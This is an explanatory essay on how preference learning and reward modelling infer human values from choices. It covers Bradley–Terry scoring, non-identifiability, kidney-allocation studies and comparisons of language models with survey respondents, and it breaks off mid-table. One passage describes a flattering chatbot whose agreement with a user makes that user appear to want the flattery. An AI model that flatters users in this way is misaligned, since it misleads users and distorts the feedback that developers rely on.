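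The rule treats a consistent preference as a strong one. If someone finds tea very slightly nicer than coffee and so always picks it, the gap between their scores would keep growing in tea's favour unless the developer limited the scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the further possibility that some of the picks used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that relies on these comparisons, reflect only a weak preference or none at all.

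### The dieter and the cake

A dieter chooses between cake and fruit 100 times and takes cake 70 times. The Bradley–Terry model scores cake 0.85 higher than fruit. If we treat the score as a measure of what she values, she values cake more than fruit.

But perhaps the sight of cake exerts a pull of 1.5 that has nothing to do with what she values. The model then becomes

P(cake) = σ(v(cake) − v(fruit) + 1.5) = 0.70

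where v is how much she values each option. The whole expression inside σ still has to equal 0.85, so v(cake) − v(fruit) is 0.85 − 1.5, or about −0.65. She now values the fruit more. Both models predict cake on 70% of days, so no number of further lunches in the same canteen would favour one over the other.

Any pull above 0.85 reverses the conclusion, and her lunch choices don't show how large the pull is. Berridge's work on wanting without liking makes some pull plausible, but it doesn't give a figure for her.

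A useful test is to have her order a day ahead, when no cake is in sight. If that removes the pull, the second model predicts that she'll order cake only 34% of the time, while the first still predicts 70%. The test relies on the assumption that advance orders are closer to what she values, but she might order fruit just because a colleague collects the forms.

### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

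Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer has to explain this behaviour as the combination of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes.

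A one-line proof shows that any reward function fits any behaviour. The observer can always pair the reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. The five accounts of the dieter below make exactly the same predictions.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | By fixed habits that would be the same whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
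| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment | As badly as possible |
| Good health and some enjoyment | Fairly well, with a weakness for cake in plain sight |
| Bad health and no enjoyment | As in the row above, but aiming for the opposite of what she wants |

Only the fourth account is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, could identify it. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The first three accounts need little more than a description of the behaviour. The fifth is the fourth with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple.

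The sensible account is probably longer than the first three because it has to include the size of each bias. For example, people offer different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full account would have to state how strong this effect is for chocolate, for wine and for each person.

The proof that any reward function fits is conclusive, but the comparison of program lengths assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments that the sensible account is long, and call this a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't rule out the fifth account.

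Watching people in more situations helps with some ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can make a learned reward function useful in new ones, even when other reward functions also fit. But more observation can't resolve this ambiguity, since the imagined observer has already seen everything. A value model could therefore predict every choice a person makes and still be wrong about what they value, unless values are just patterns of choice.

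### Assumptions that could separate values from mistakes

People regularly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Nobody believes, for example, that the dieter wants bad health and keeps failing to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Developers could build some of these into a machine, perhaps including the assumption that people rarely try to ruin their own lives.

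However, people don't share all of these assumptions. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer would have to decide whose assumptions to use, much as Brandt and Harsanyi had to decide which states of mind were clear enough to count.

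Another approach is to build in biases that psychologists have already measured. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. If experiments showed that visible food typically exerts a pull of about 1.5, the dieter's model could include that figure. This is much better than treating her lapses as random, because a program that treats all errors as random will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. The model could still be wrong about her if the pull varies a lot between people.

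Some mistakes disappear as people learn. A newcomer to a city may take the slow bus for weeks before she discovers the tram. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. They prove that some methods are guaranteed to work well under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

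*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) addresses lasting biases, which may include the dieter's weakness for cake. The paper recommends intervening instead of only observing, because a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in an environment with different payoffs. Asking the dieter to order in advance is one such intervention, but it still requires an assumption about which of her choices to trust.

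Evidence of how a person reasoned while making a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and he has been playing with great confidence. She matches his bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. If she wants money, she has worked out that her cards will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has taken his confidence as a sign that he holds those two cards.

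An observer who could see whether Alice was calculating odds or studying Bob's face would know which goal she had. If Alice is human, the observer would also have to know what her brain signals represent, and theories of valence and reward still differ on that. Asking her would be easier, but she may not want to reveal her goal in front of Bob.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they said they wanted

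Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a huge scale. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. If people engage with posts they would rather not see, a feed built this way will make the same mistake as the first model of the dieter.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, they collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. For each post, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like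 it.

The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent posts, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They also made readers feel angrier (0.27) and happier (0.12). Overall, readers wanted the algorithm's selections slightly more than the recent posts (0.06), but they wanted its political selections less (−0.18).

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten posts the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, so the algorithm had amplified these emotions beyond what users said they wanted. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people want from political posts, but much weaker evidence about other posts, where engagement and stated wishes roughly agreed.

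Users' stated preferences also showed some bias. The third feed contained less hostility between political groups, but mainly because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users each chose from roughly twenty posts, half of which the algorithm had picked, so few of the posts may have been civil ones from opponents. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole.

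The audit describes an algorithm from 2023, but chatbots now raise a similar concern. *From Observation to Intervention* describes a loop in which a flattering chatbot confirms what a user already expects. The user never sees evidence against those expectations, and their behaviour then makes it look as if they wanted the flattery.

### Does a model learn the value or the surface feature?

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and by coincidence they all work in family medicine. Based on her choices so far, an assistant recommending her next doctor could reasonably look for either someone who explains things well or another family doctor.

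Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of coincidence into a test for language models in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They invented users who choose between AI agents. One user, for example, might always choose an agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The language model reads up to 40 such choices, then predicts whether the user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the writing style, so guessing would get 0.50.

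The researchers checked their materials with human participants, who could usually tell values from surface features. When participants knew which value a user preferred, they predicted in 91% of 200 trials that the user would choose the matching option. In another 210 trials, they identified which option expressed which value and surface feature with 98% accuracy.

The nine language models followed the user's underlying value only 30% of the time on average, and all of them scored below chance. Telling them to follow that value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate varied by value and was 51% when the user's value was tradition.

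More examples made no difference, which makes sense because every example fits both explanations equally well, just as more lunches fit both models of the dieter. The low scores show which explanation the models favour when the evidence fits both. In real life, the two explanations would rarely coincide perfectly, and someone who always picks formal agents may simply like formality. The checks also don't show how people would score on the test itself, because participants knew the user's value or which values to look for.

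The scores are still hard to dismiss, since the models stayed below chance when they were instructed to follow the value. They did much better when told which values the options expressed, so they seem to have had trouble working out the value from the choices. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### One score for people who disagree

So far each set of choices has come from one person, but reward models usually learn from many people's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when raters disagree and the reward model has no information about who made each comparison (*Distributional Preference Learning*, 2023). They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons a reply wins against the others.

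Suppose 100 people rank a blunt, a balanced and a gentle reply. Fifty-five rank them in that order, and the other 45 put the balanced reply first, the gentle one second and the blunt one last.

| Reply | Comparisons won | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 55% against balanced, 55% against gentle | 55% |
| Balanced | 45% against blunt, 100% against gentle | 72.5% |
| Gentle | 45% against blunt, 0% against balanced | 22.5% |

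The balanced reply gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the blunt one to either alternative. The balanced reply may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But Halpern and colleagues note that this scoring rule can favour bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 55 people who like bluntness claimed to prefer the gentle reply to the balanced one, the balanced reply's average would fall to 45% and the blunt one would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic rating as a risk of RLHF, along with the loss of rare but important preferences.

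Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of such a loss. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from low-income families. Let's say that including the information slightly annoys 80 of 100 users, a loss of 1 point each, and benefits the other 20 by 10 points each. Including it gives a net benefit of 120 points, but the Bradley–Terry rule scores it 1.39 below leaving it out, because the comparisons record which option each user preferred but not how strongly.

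Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. The ranking will usually be right if people's judgements vary randomly to the same degree for every reply, but it goes wrong when one group has much more at stake. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the students who need the grant, but it could also let a few people with extreme views decide the ranking.

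A score can hide disagreement among raters. If 100 raters don't care which of two replies they get and pick at random, the gap between the replies' scores will be about zero. It will also be about zero if 50 raters love the first reply and hate the second, and the other 50 feel the reverse. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to tell these groups apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. How long raters take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

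In practice, reward models may not learn that opinion is divided. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the models scored two replies as far apart when people disagreed about which was better as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's answers. More recently, Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's answer for each pair of replies, which removes the disagreement before training begins.

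Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a range of scores for each reply. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The ranges were wider when the model learned from both groups, so the method detected a conflict that nobody had labelled. When they judged replies by the low end of the range, a harmful reply beat a safe one in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. A range still doesn't show which reply a particular user would want.

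### Telling the reward model whom it is scoring for

A developer could give the reward model a description of the user, so that the same reply gets different scores for a student who needs a grant and one who doesn't. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They paired each of 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, with each of 16 sets of style preferences, such as whether replies should be warm or brief, to describe 288 users. Six models, some trained reward models and others language models acting as judges, then had to choose which of two replies suited each user.

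The best model chose correctly 42% of the time with no description of the user and about 75% of the time with a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, it chose correctly over 99% of the time. That last figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that a strong language model could judge perfectly under those conditions. But it still suggests that the difficulty is finding the relevant facts in a long profile.

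When one reply fitted the user's values and the other fitted their preferred style, the models chose the one that fitted the style more often, by 33 percentage points on average. The bias remained when the researchers cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so the larger number of value statements in the full profile does not fully explain it. Without a profile, the models tended to choose secular replies over traditional ones, so overlooking part of a profile would disadvantage religious users more.

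These profiles come from real survey answers, but the benchmark is scored on the assumption that users always want the reply closest to their values. A devout user who asked about the arguments for and against prayer might want a balanced answer, and a model that chose one would be marked wrong.

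## How are values elicited from people, and how steady are the answers?

Ghate and colleagues could give their models a user's values because people had already answered a long survey. Questionnaires are only one way to learn what people value, and the other methods have different flaws.

| Method | What the person does | What the researcher computes | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating questionnaire | Rates statements or portraits, as in the PVQ | An average for each value | People rate everything highly, or describe who they would like to be |
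| Forced pairwise choice | Picks one of two options | A score for each option | The pick hides the reason, and any indecision |
| Conjoint design | Picks between options that vary on the same list of features | A weight for each feature | The person may not decide by adding up features |
| Active learning | Answers questions that a program selects one at a time | The probability of each possible set of weights | The program seeks out close calls, where answers are least steady |
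| Open questioning by a language model | Explains their views in a conversation | A summary, or predictions based on the transcript | The questions can steer the answers |
| Moral graph | Describes what they attend to in a choice, then judges which values are wiser | A network of values | The judgements may depend on how someone presents the values |

A respondent can say on a questionnaire that waiting time and life expectancy are both extremely important. Choosing between a patient who has waited longer and one who would live longer forces her to trade one off against the other, but she has to pick even if she can't rank the two.

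Conjoint designs separate the effects of features that happen to occur together, as when a patient's favourite doctors all gave good explanations and all worked in family medicine. The researcher varies each feature independently over many choices, so the effect of good explanations can be distinguished from the effect of the specialty. The researcher still chooses the list of features, and a consideration left off it can't receive a weight.

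### One round of active learning

Suppose a program is estimating how Nadia weighs a patient's dependent children against the years of life a transplant would add. It starts by assigning a 25% probability to each of four possible weights for one child: 1, 4, 8 and 15 extra years. It also assumes that she chooses in line with her weights 90% of the time.

The program first compares the questions it could ask. In each, patient A has one more child than patient B, and B would gain more years. For each question, it calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty, measured in bits. (Learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit.)

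| Extra years for B | Chance that Nadia picks A | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0.41 bits |
| 6 | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 20 | 10% | 0 bits |

The last question is useless because Nadia should favour B under all four possibilities. The program asks the second, and she picks B. The program then multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that answer, which is 0.9 if a child counts for 1 or 4 years and 0.1 if a child counts for 8 or 15. After rescaling, the four probabilities are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. In the next round, the question about 2 years is the most useful of these because it separates the two leading possibilities.

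This saves Nadia from answering dozens of easy questions. But *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) points out that difficult choices, which reveal the most about where a person draws the line, are also where people's answers are least stable. If Nadia follows her weights only 70% of the time on close calls, her answer gives only 0.12 bits of information and should have moved the probabilities only to 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%. A program that assumes she follows them 90% of the time will become confident too quickly.

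### Open questions and the moral graph

In an open conversation, such as Park and colleagues' automated interviews, people can raise considerations that nobody listed in advance. But these conversations don't give each consideration a weight that can be inspected, so if a prediction based on the transcript is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the person was unclear, the interviewer asked the wrong thing or the model misread the transcript.

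To build their moral graph, Klingefjord and colleagues first have a chatbot ask each participant how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion. The chatbot asks follow-up questions until it can write a card listing what the participant thinks is worth attending to. Participants then judge whether people in stories became wiser when they moved from one card's value to another's. If most participants think that someone who used to stress obedience grew wiser by helping a girl find people she trusts, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second. Developers can then favour the values that the arrows lead to for that kind of request.

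In a 2024 trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't chosen as the wisest. These results are encouraging for a method that deals with divisive questions, but they don't show that the same people would produce the same cards a month later. The graph also records which values participants consider an improvement, so it is closer to what they would want with better information than to what they value now.

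### How choices about kidneys become weights

Kidney allocation is a good test case because kidneys are scarce and deciding who gets one first is partly a moral question. In 2020 Rachel Freedman and colleagues proposed using the public's moral views to break ties in kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap them. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) explains that they pooled everyone's pairwise choices into a single set of scores. This assumes that people's preferences are similar enough for one set to represent them, but the respondents' choices varied greatly.

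Boerstler and colleagues instead estimated weights for each person. In their first study, participants chose between two fictional patients who differed in decades of life gained, dependent children, daily drinks before diagnosis and serious past crimes. The formula is the Bradley–Terry rule, with each patient's score built from these features:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = β_life · d_life + β_children · d_children + β_drinks · d_drinks + β_crimes · d_crimes

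Each d is patient A's value for a feature minus patient B's, and each β is the weight that best fits the person's choices. Suppose one participant's weights are 1.2 per decade, 0.8 per child, −0.3 per daily drink and −0.9 per conviction. Patient A would gain two decades, has no children, had two drinks a day and has no convictions. Patient B would gain one decade, has two children, didn't drink and has one conviction. The sum is 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.9, or −0.1, so the model gives A a 48% chance of getting the kidney. Without B's conviction, the sum would be −1.0 and A's chance would fall to 27%.

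### What the weights miss

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about which features should count and why, and asked them to think aloud about three pairs of patients. Half used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per unit can't express. For example, some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5–10 years on average. A fixed weight would count every year equally. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many.

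Some participants would use contested features, such as the number of dependents, only to break ties. Giving such a feature a small weight poorly approximates this rule, because a large enough difference in the number of dependents would still outweigh a real difference in medical benefit. Several participants also ignored small differences in features they considered important, which simplified their decisions.

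People can also give a factor the same weight for different reasons. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that he wouldn't look after the new kidney, while others held him responsible for his past behaviour. If he has since completed treatment and stopped drinking, the first group has much less reason to count the drinking against him, but the second may have almost as much as before. A model that has learned only "−0.3 per drink" can't predict this difference.

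Six of the 20 interviewees expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and four changed their opinions during the interview. So an interview can change the views it is meant to record, and there is no obvious reason a chatbot's questions would be different. People may also give reasons they thought of only after choosing. But many of the rules they described are easy to check. If someone says that waiting matters only after five years, a researcher can give her pairs of patients to choose between, with waits above and below that.

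The interviews are good evidence that such rules exist, but 20 people are too few to show how common each one is. The interviews also don't show that weights predict badly. Boerstler and colleagues fitted random forests, a type of model that can represent thresholds, to each participant's choices. The models' average accuracy was about 90%.

### Fitting a more flexible formula

If fixed weights are the problem, a researcher can assume less about the formula. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study people who score something on several criteria and then give it an overall rating. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. Their program fits a function to the ratings, limits how far it can depart from a weighted sum, and sets that limit using ratings held back from the fitting.

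A guest might rate a hotel entirely by its worst feature. Better service doesn't raise her rating while the room is dirty, so no fixed weight for service is right. In simulations of preferences like hers with 1,000 ratings, a weighted sum had over 13 times the error of the flexible method. Kitch and Shah also prove that for some preferences, even weighted sums with thresholds and interactions can be about as bad as guessing, up to a constant factor.

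Real hotel reviews gave a more modest result. For about 332,000 Tripadvisor reviews from 2019, the average squared error was 0.245 with a weighted sum and 0.217 with the flexible method. In the test data, about 0.204 of this was irreducible error, which remains even with the best possible function of this kind. The flexible method therefore cut the reducible part from 0.041 to 0.013. It described what guests care about in general much better, but predicted their ratings only slightly better.

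Kitch and Shah then compared how people and language models reviewed papers submitted to a 2024 AI conference. Each reviewer scored a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and rated it overall from 1 to 10.

| Reviewer | Irreducible error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.311–0.330 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 1.139 | 1.122–1.153 |
| Human reviewers | 1.251 | 1.228–1.267 |

These figures describe how consistently each kind of reviewer turned criteria into a rating, so for the two models, both from 2024, they concern standards the models applied themselves. The human figure pools thousands of reviews by different people, so it includes their disagreements about what makes a good paper and doesn't show that one person is four times as inconsistent as GPT-4o. A low figure isn't always good, since a reviewer who gave every paper a 6 would score zero.

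The method also assumes that more of a feature is always better or always worse, which can fail when people choose who should get a kidney. Patients in Boerstler and colleagues' second study ranged from underweight to very morbidly obese, and someone who favours patients of normal weight would rank both extremes lower. A researcher would have to recode weight before making that assumption.

### How often people reverse their own choices

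Fitting a formula to people's choices assumes that those choices are fairly steady. Boerstler and colleagues tested this in two studies by asking people to choose between pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared every time, with the order of the features and patients shuffled. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and analysed the 19 who answered at least half of the questions. For the second, they recruited 82 and analysed the 52 who met the same threshold.

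When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the second study, three pairs divided opinion, and participants departed from their usual answer to these 12–14% of the time. The 14% figure has a 95% interval of roughly 10–18%, based on about 52 people. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

At a departure rate of 14%, someone who usually picks patient A does so 86% of the time, and two of her answers will disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A researcher who asks her only once can't tell whether she gave her usual answer.

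People don't seem to have reversed their choices out of haste. For one pair of patients, they took an average of 13.7 seconds over their unusual answers and 9.1 seconds over their usual ones. Answers were less stable when people's own weights gave the two patients similar scores (the Spearman correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.54). Some people may have been indifferent, in which case alternating between the patients isn't inconsistent. An "I can't decide" button would help identify them.

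Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of two different people. This small gap isn't a fair measure of people's consistency, because each same-person model used only one session, while the models of different people used all of their sessions and so had much more data. Even for an imaginary participant who followed one rule perfectly, models of separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

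### Changed minds and noise

Suppose two people are each asked eight times to choose between the same two patients, A and B. One answers AAAABBBB, and the other answers ABBABAAB. Both choose each patient half the time, so they get the same stability score. But the first person has probably changed her mind, so a model should follow her later answers. The second person probably hasn't decided, and the model should reflect that.

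Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate these cases in a larger study of kidney choices. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. They departed from their usual answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Even 20% may sound steadier than it is, because someone who saw a pair six times and tossed a coin each time would appear to depart from her "usual" answer only about 34% of the time. Whichever patient she chose more often would count as her usual answer.

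The researchers also fitted a model to each session and divided participants at the median on both measures.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of successive sessions | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | More alike | 147 | They relied more on the few features they cared about most |
| Steadier | Less alike | 49 | The same, but they started out using more features |
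| Less steady | More alike | 55 | Little; they kept using many features |
| Less steady | Less alike | 153 | They kept using many features, and the weights moved a lot |

People in the first two groups may have worked out what mattered to them as they went along, in which case a model should learn from their later answers. But the data also fit the explanation that they got tired and stopped reading the other features, which would make their earlier answers better evidence.

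The last group seems to contain people whose priorities changed, but noise could produce the same pattern. If someone's answers are partly random, models fitted to different sets of 60 answers will differ even if the person's priorities stay the same. The best evidence of real change is that, in three of four tests, models trained on this group's answers got worse at predicting later answers as time went on. Steady noise would make a model inaccurate from the start, but its accuracy wouldn't decline over time. Growing fatigue could still explain the decline.

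Models fitted to individuals had error rates 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first, so a developer who reports only average accuracy could overlook the people the system serves worst. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone usually can't show why a person's answers changed, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Their sessions covered only days, and people's answers might change more over a decade. The participants were members of the public deciding about imaginary patients, and doctors might give steadier answers.

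### Do stated values predict chosen actions?

People's answers can also change when researchers ask about a situation instead of asking about values directly. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of question using ValAct-15K, a set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. In one question, a separated mother learns that her three-year-old's father is taking him to meet a new girlfriend, although the parents had agreed to discuss this first. The options, each representing a different Schwartz value, include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting to clarify the agreement, and focusing on how much fun the boy will have.

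The researchers recruited 55 Americans and analysed the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Each filled in a 40-item version of the PVQ and then answered about 110 of the scenario questions. Ten language models also did both tasks, answering the PVQ about themselves. The researchers then computed two profiles of the ten values for each person and model, one from the questionnaire and one from how often they chose each value's option.

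The correlation between the two profiles was 0.41 for people and averaged 0.32 for the models. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting. However, the human figure appears to come from comparing the group's average profiles on the two tasks. That gives only ten data points, one per value, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. The study therefore can't rule out either a strong link between people's stated values and their choices or no link at all.

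A correlation could also be weak simply because some kinds of advice are more sensible, so people with different values often choose them. Someone might propose a meeting because it is likely to work, whatever she values most. The results fit this explanation, since the average choices of people and models were almost identical (0.99), as were the choices of any two models (at least 0.99). The participants were also advising strangers, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show what they would do in their own lives.

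Individuals differed widely, with correlations between two people's profiles ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. To find out whether stated values predict a person's choices, researchers would have to check whether, for example, people who give tradition higher ratings also pick the traditional option more often than other people. This study's data could test that only roughly. When participants saw five of the questions again with the options reordered, they gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The questionnaire was also short, so it could estimate how often each person chose a given value only to within about 15 percentage points.

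## How accurately do language models describe what groups of people value?

One person's answers are noisy, but much of the noise cancels out across thousands of people. A language model could therefore describe a country's values well even if it misjudges many people who live there. To measure how well a model describes a population, researchers usually take a survey that the population has already answered, ask the model the same questions, and compare the answers.

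The wording of the prompt affects what a study measures. If the prompt contains only the survey question, the answer shows the values the model expresses by default and is evidence only about the model's own output. To test what the model attributes to people, researchers can tell it to answer as a persona, such as a 60-year-old Polish farmer, or ask it for a forecast, such as the percentage of Polish farmers who would agree.

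### The right average and the wrong spread

Suppose 100 residents of a town rate how important it is to keep religious customs, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). A researcher then asks a model to answer the same question 100 times as a resident of the town.

| Answer | Residents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 |

Both columns average exactly 3, although 80 of the 100 residents feel strongly about religious customs and disagree with each other. A council that looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the residents are lukewarm and that the model had described them perfectly. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.84 for the residents and 0.45 for the model. Another way to compare the columns is to count how many of the model's answers would have to change to reproduce the residents' column, which is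 80.

A model can get the spread of answers right on every question and still be wrong about how each person's answers combine. Suppose half of the residents rate tradition highly, the other half rate adventure highly, and nobody rates both highly. A simulated town could have half of its residents rate each value highly and still contain 25 people who rate both highly.

### Ten models and 50,116 survey respondents

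*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared language models' default answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who took the European Social Survey in 2023–24. The questions included the 21 portraits of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) and others on trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights. The researchers asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek each question 20 times in English, and used each model's most common answer.

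They scored each question by how far apart the person and the model were:

score = 1 − (distance between the two answers / number of options)

If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The ten models' average scores on the 45 questions that every model answered ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

A model that gave the exact middle of every scale would score at least 0.5 with everyone, so these figures are less impressive than they look. In the invented town, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.64 on average and one that always answers 5 scores 0.60, even though 40 residents chose 5 and none chose 3. Wightman and colleagues found that Mistral Large and one of the two Claude Opus models tended to give middle answers, which may partly explain why both are among the three highest scorers. The overall scores shifted when the researchers allowed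 for variation in the models' answers, but the differences between groups of people stayed about the same.

| Better matched | Less well matched | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most at ease with their household income | People least at ease with it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

The largest of these differences is a little under half a step on a five-point scale. The models also came closer to people with more education, higher incomes, white-collar jobs and an interest in politics, and were further from religious people. But they matched people living on farms or in the countryside better than people in big cities. Results for the youngest and oldest respondents depended on the model.

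Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and gay rights may account for some of the pattern, because most of the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. The comparison leaves out eight questions that at least one model never answered, including questions about where people place themselves between left and right and how often they think women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The differences between groups might have been larger if every model had answered these divisive questions.

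### How much a person's country explains

Some countries have more people of the kinds that the models match poorly, but this probably explains little of why countries like Bulgaria scored lower than countries like Sweden. When the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of incomes, religions, occupations and other characteristics, the differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.032 to 0.029. The reweighting couldn't balance the countries perfectly, especially on religion.

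A respondent's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how closely people's views matched a language model's, depending on the model. This was at least about as much as 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and those characteristics combined explained 28–43%, so most of the variation was between people who were similar on every characteristic the researchers used. An assistant that adjusted its answers to a user's nationality, age and income would still miss most of this variation.

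Country mattered much less for most models when the researchers used only the PVQ portraits. The broader questions may reflect a country's current politics and media as well as its people's values. Two people who both care deeply about fairness might disagree about whether the European Union should integrate further. Whether a model fits Swedish values better than Bulgarian ones therefore depends partly on whether opinions about the European Union count as values.

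### Disagreeing with people and misjudging them

Wightman and colleagues didn't ask the models to adopt a persona or predict people's answers, so their results don't show that the models describe anyone's values inaccurately. A model might answer a question about adoption by same-sex couples differently from many Bulgarians and still predict their answers accurately.

Default answers matter most when a model advises someone it has no information about. If it treats a young woman's wish to follow her parents' customs as a problem to overcome, it may give her bad advice even if it could have predicted her values. When a model is used in place of a survey, its default answers matter much less than whether it can describe other people when asked.

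Running a model repeatedly doesn't reproduce the range of values in a population either. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77% of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek V4 did so for 15%. DeepSeek's greater variation comes from randomness in how the model generates text, and there's no reason to expect it to resemble the differences between people's values.

### What GPT-4o got wrong about men, women and voters

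Personas should produce more realistic differences if the model knows how the groups differ. Han and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o, a model from 2024, personas that varied by characteristics such as gender, age and politics. They compared the personas' value scores with those of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey.

| Comparison | Real difference | Difference in GPT-4o's answers |
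|---|---|---|
| Tradition, men minus women | −0.11 | +0.58 |
| Conformity, men minus women | 0.02 in size | +0.51 |
| Self-direction, men minus women | +0.03 | −0.37 |
| Hedonism, left minus right | +0.03 | +0.74 |
| Stimulation, left minus right | +0.07 | +0.39 |

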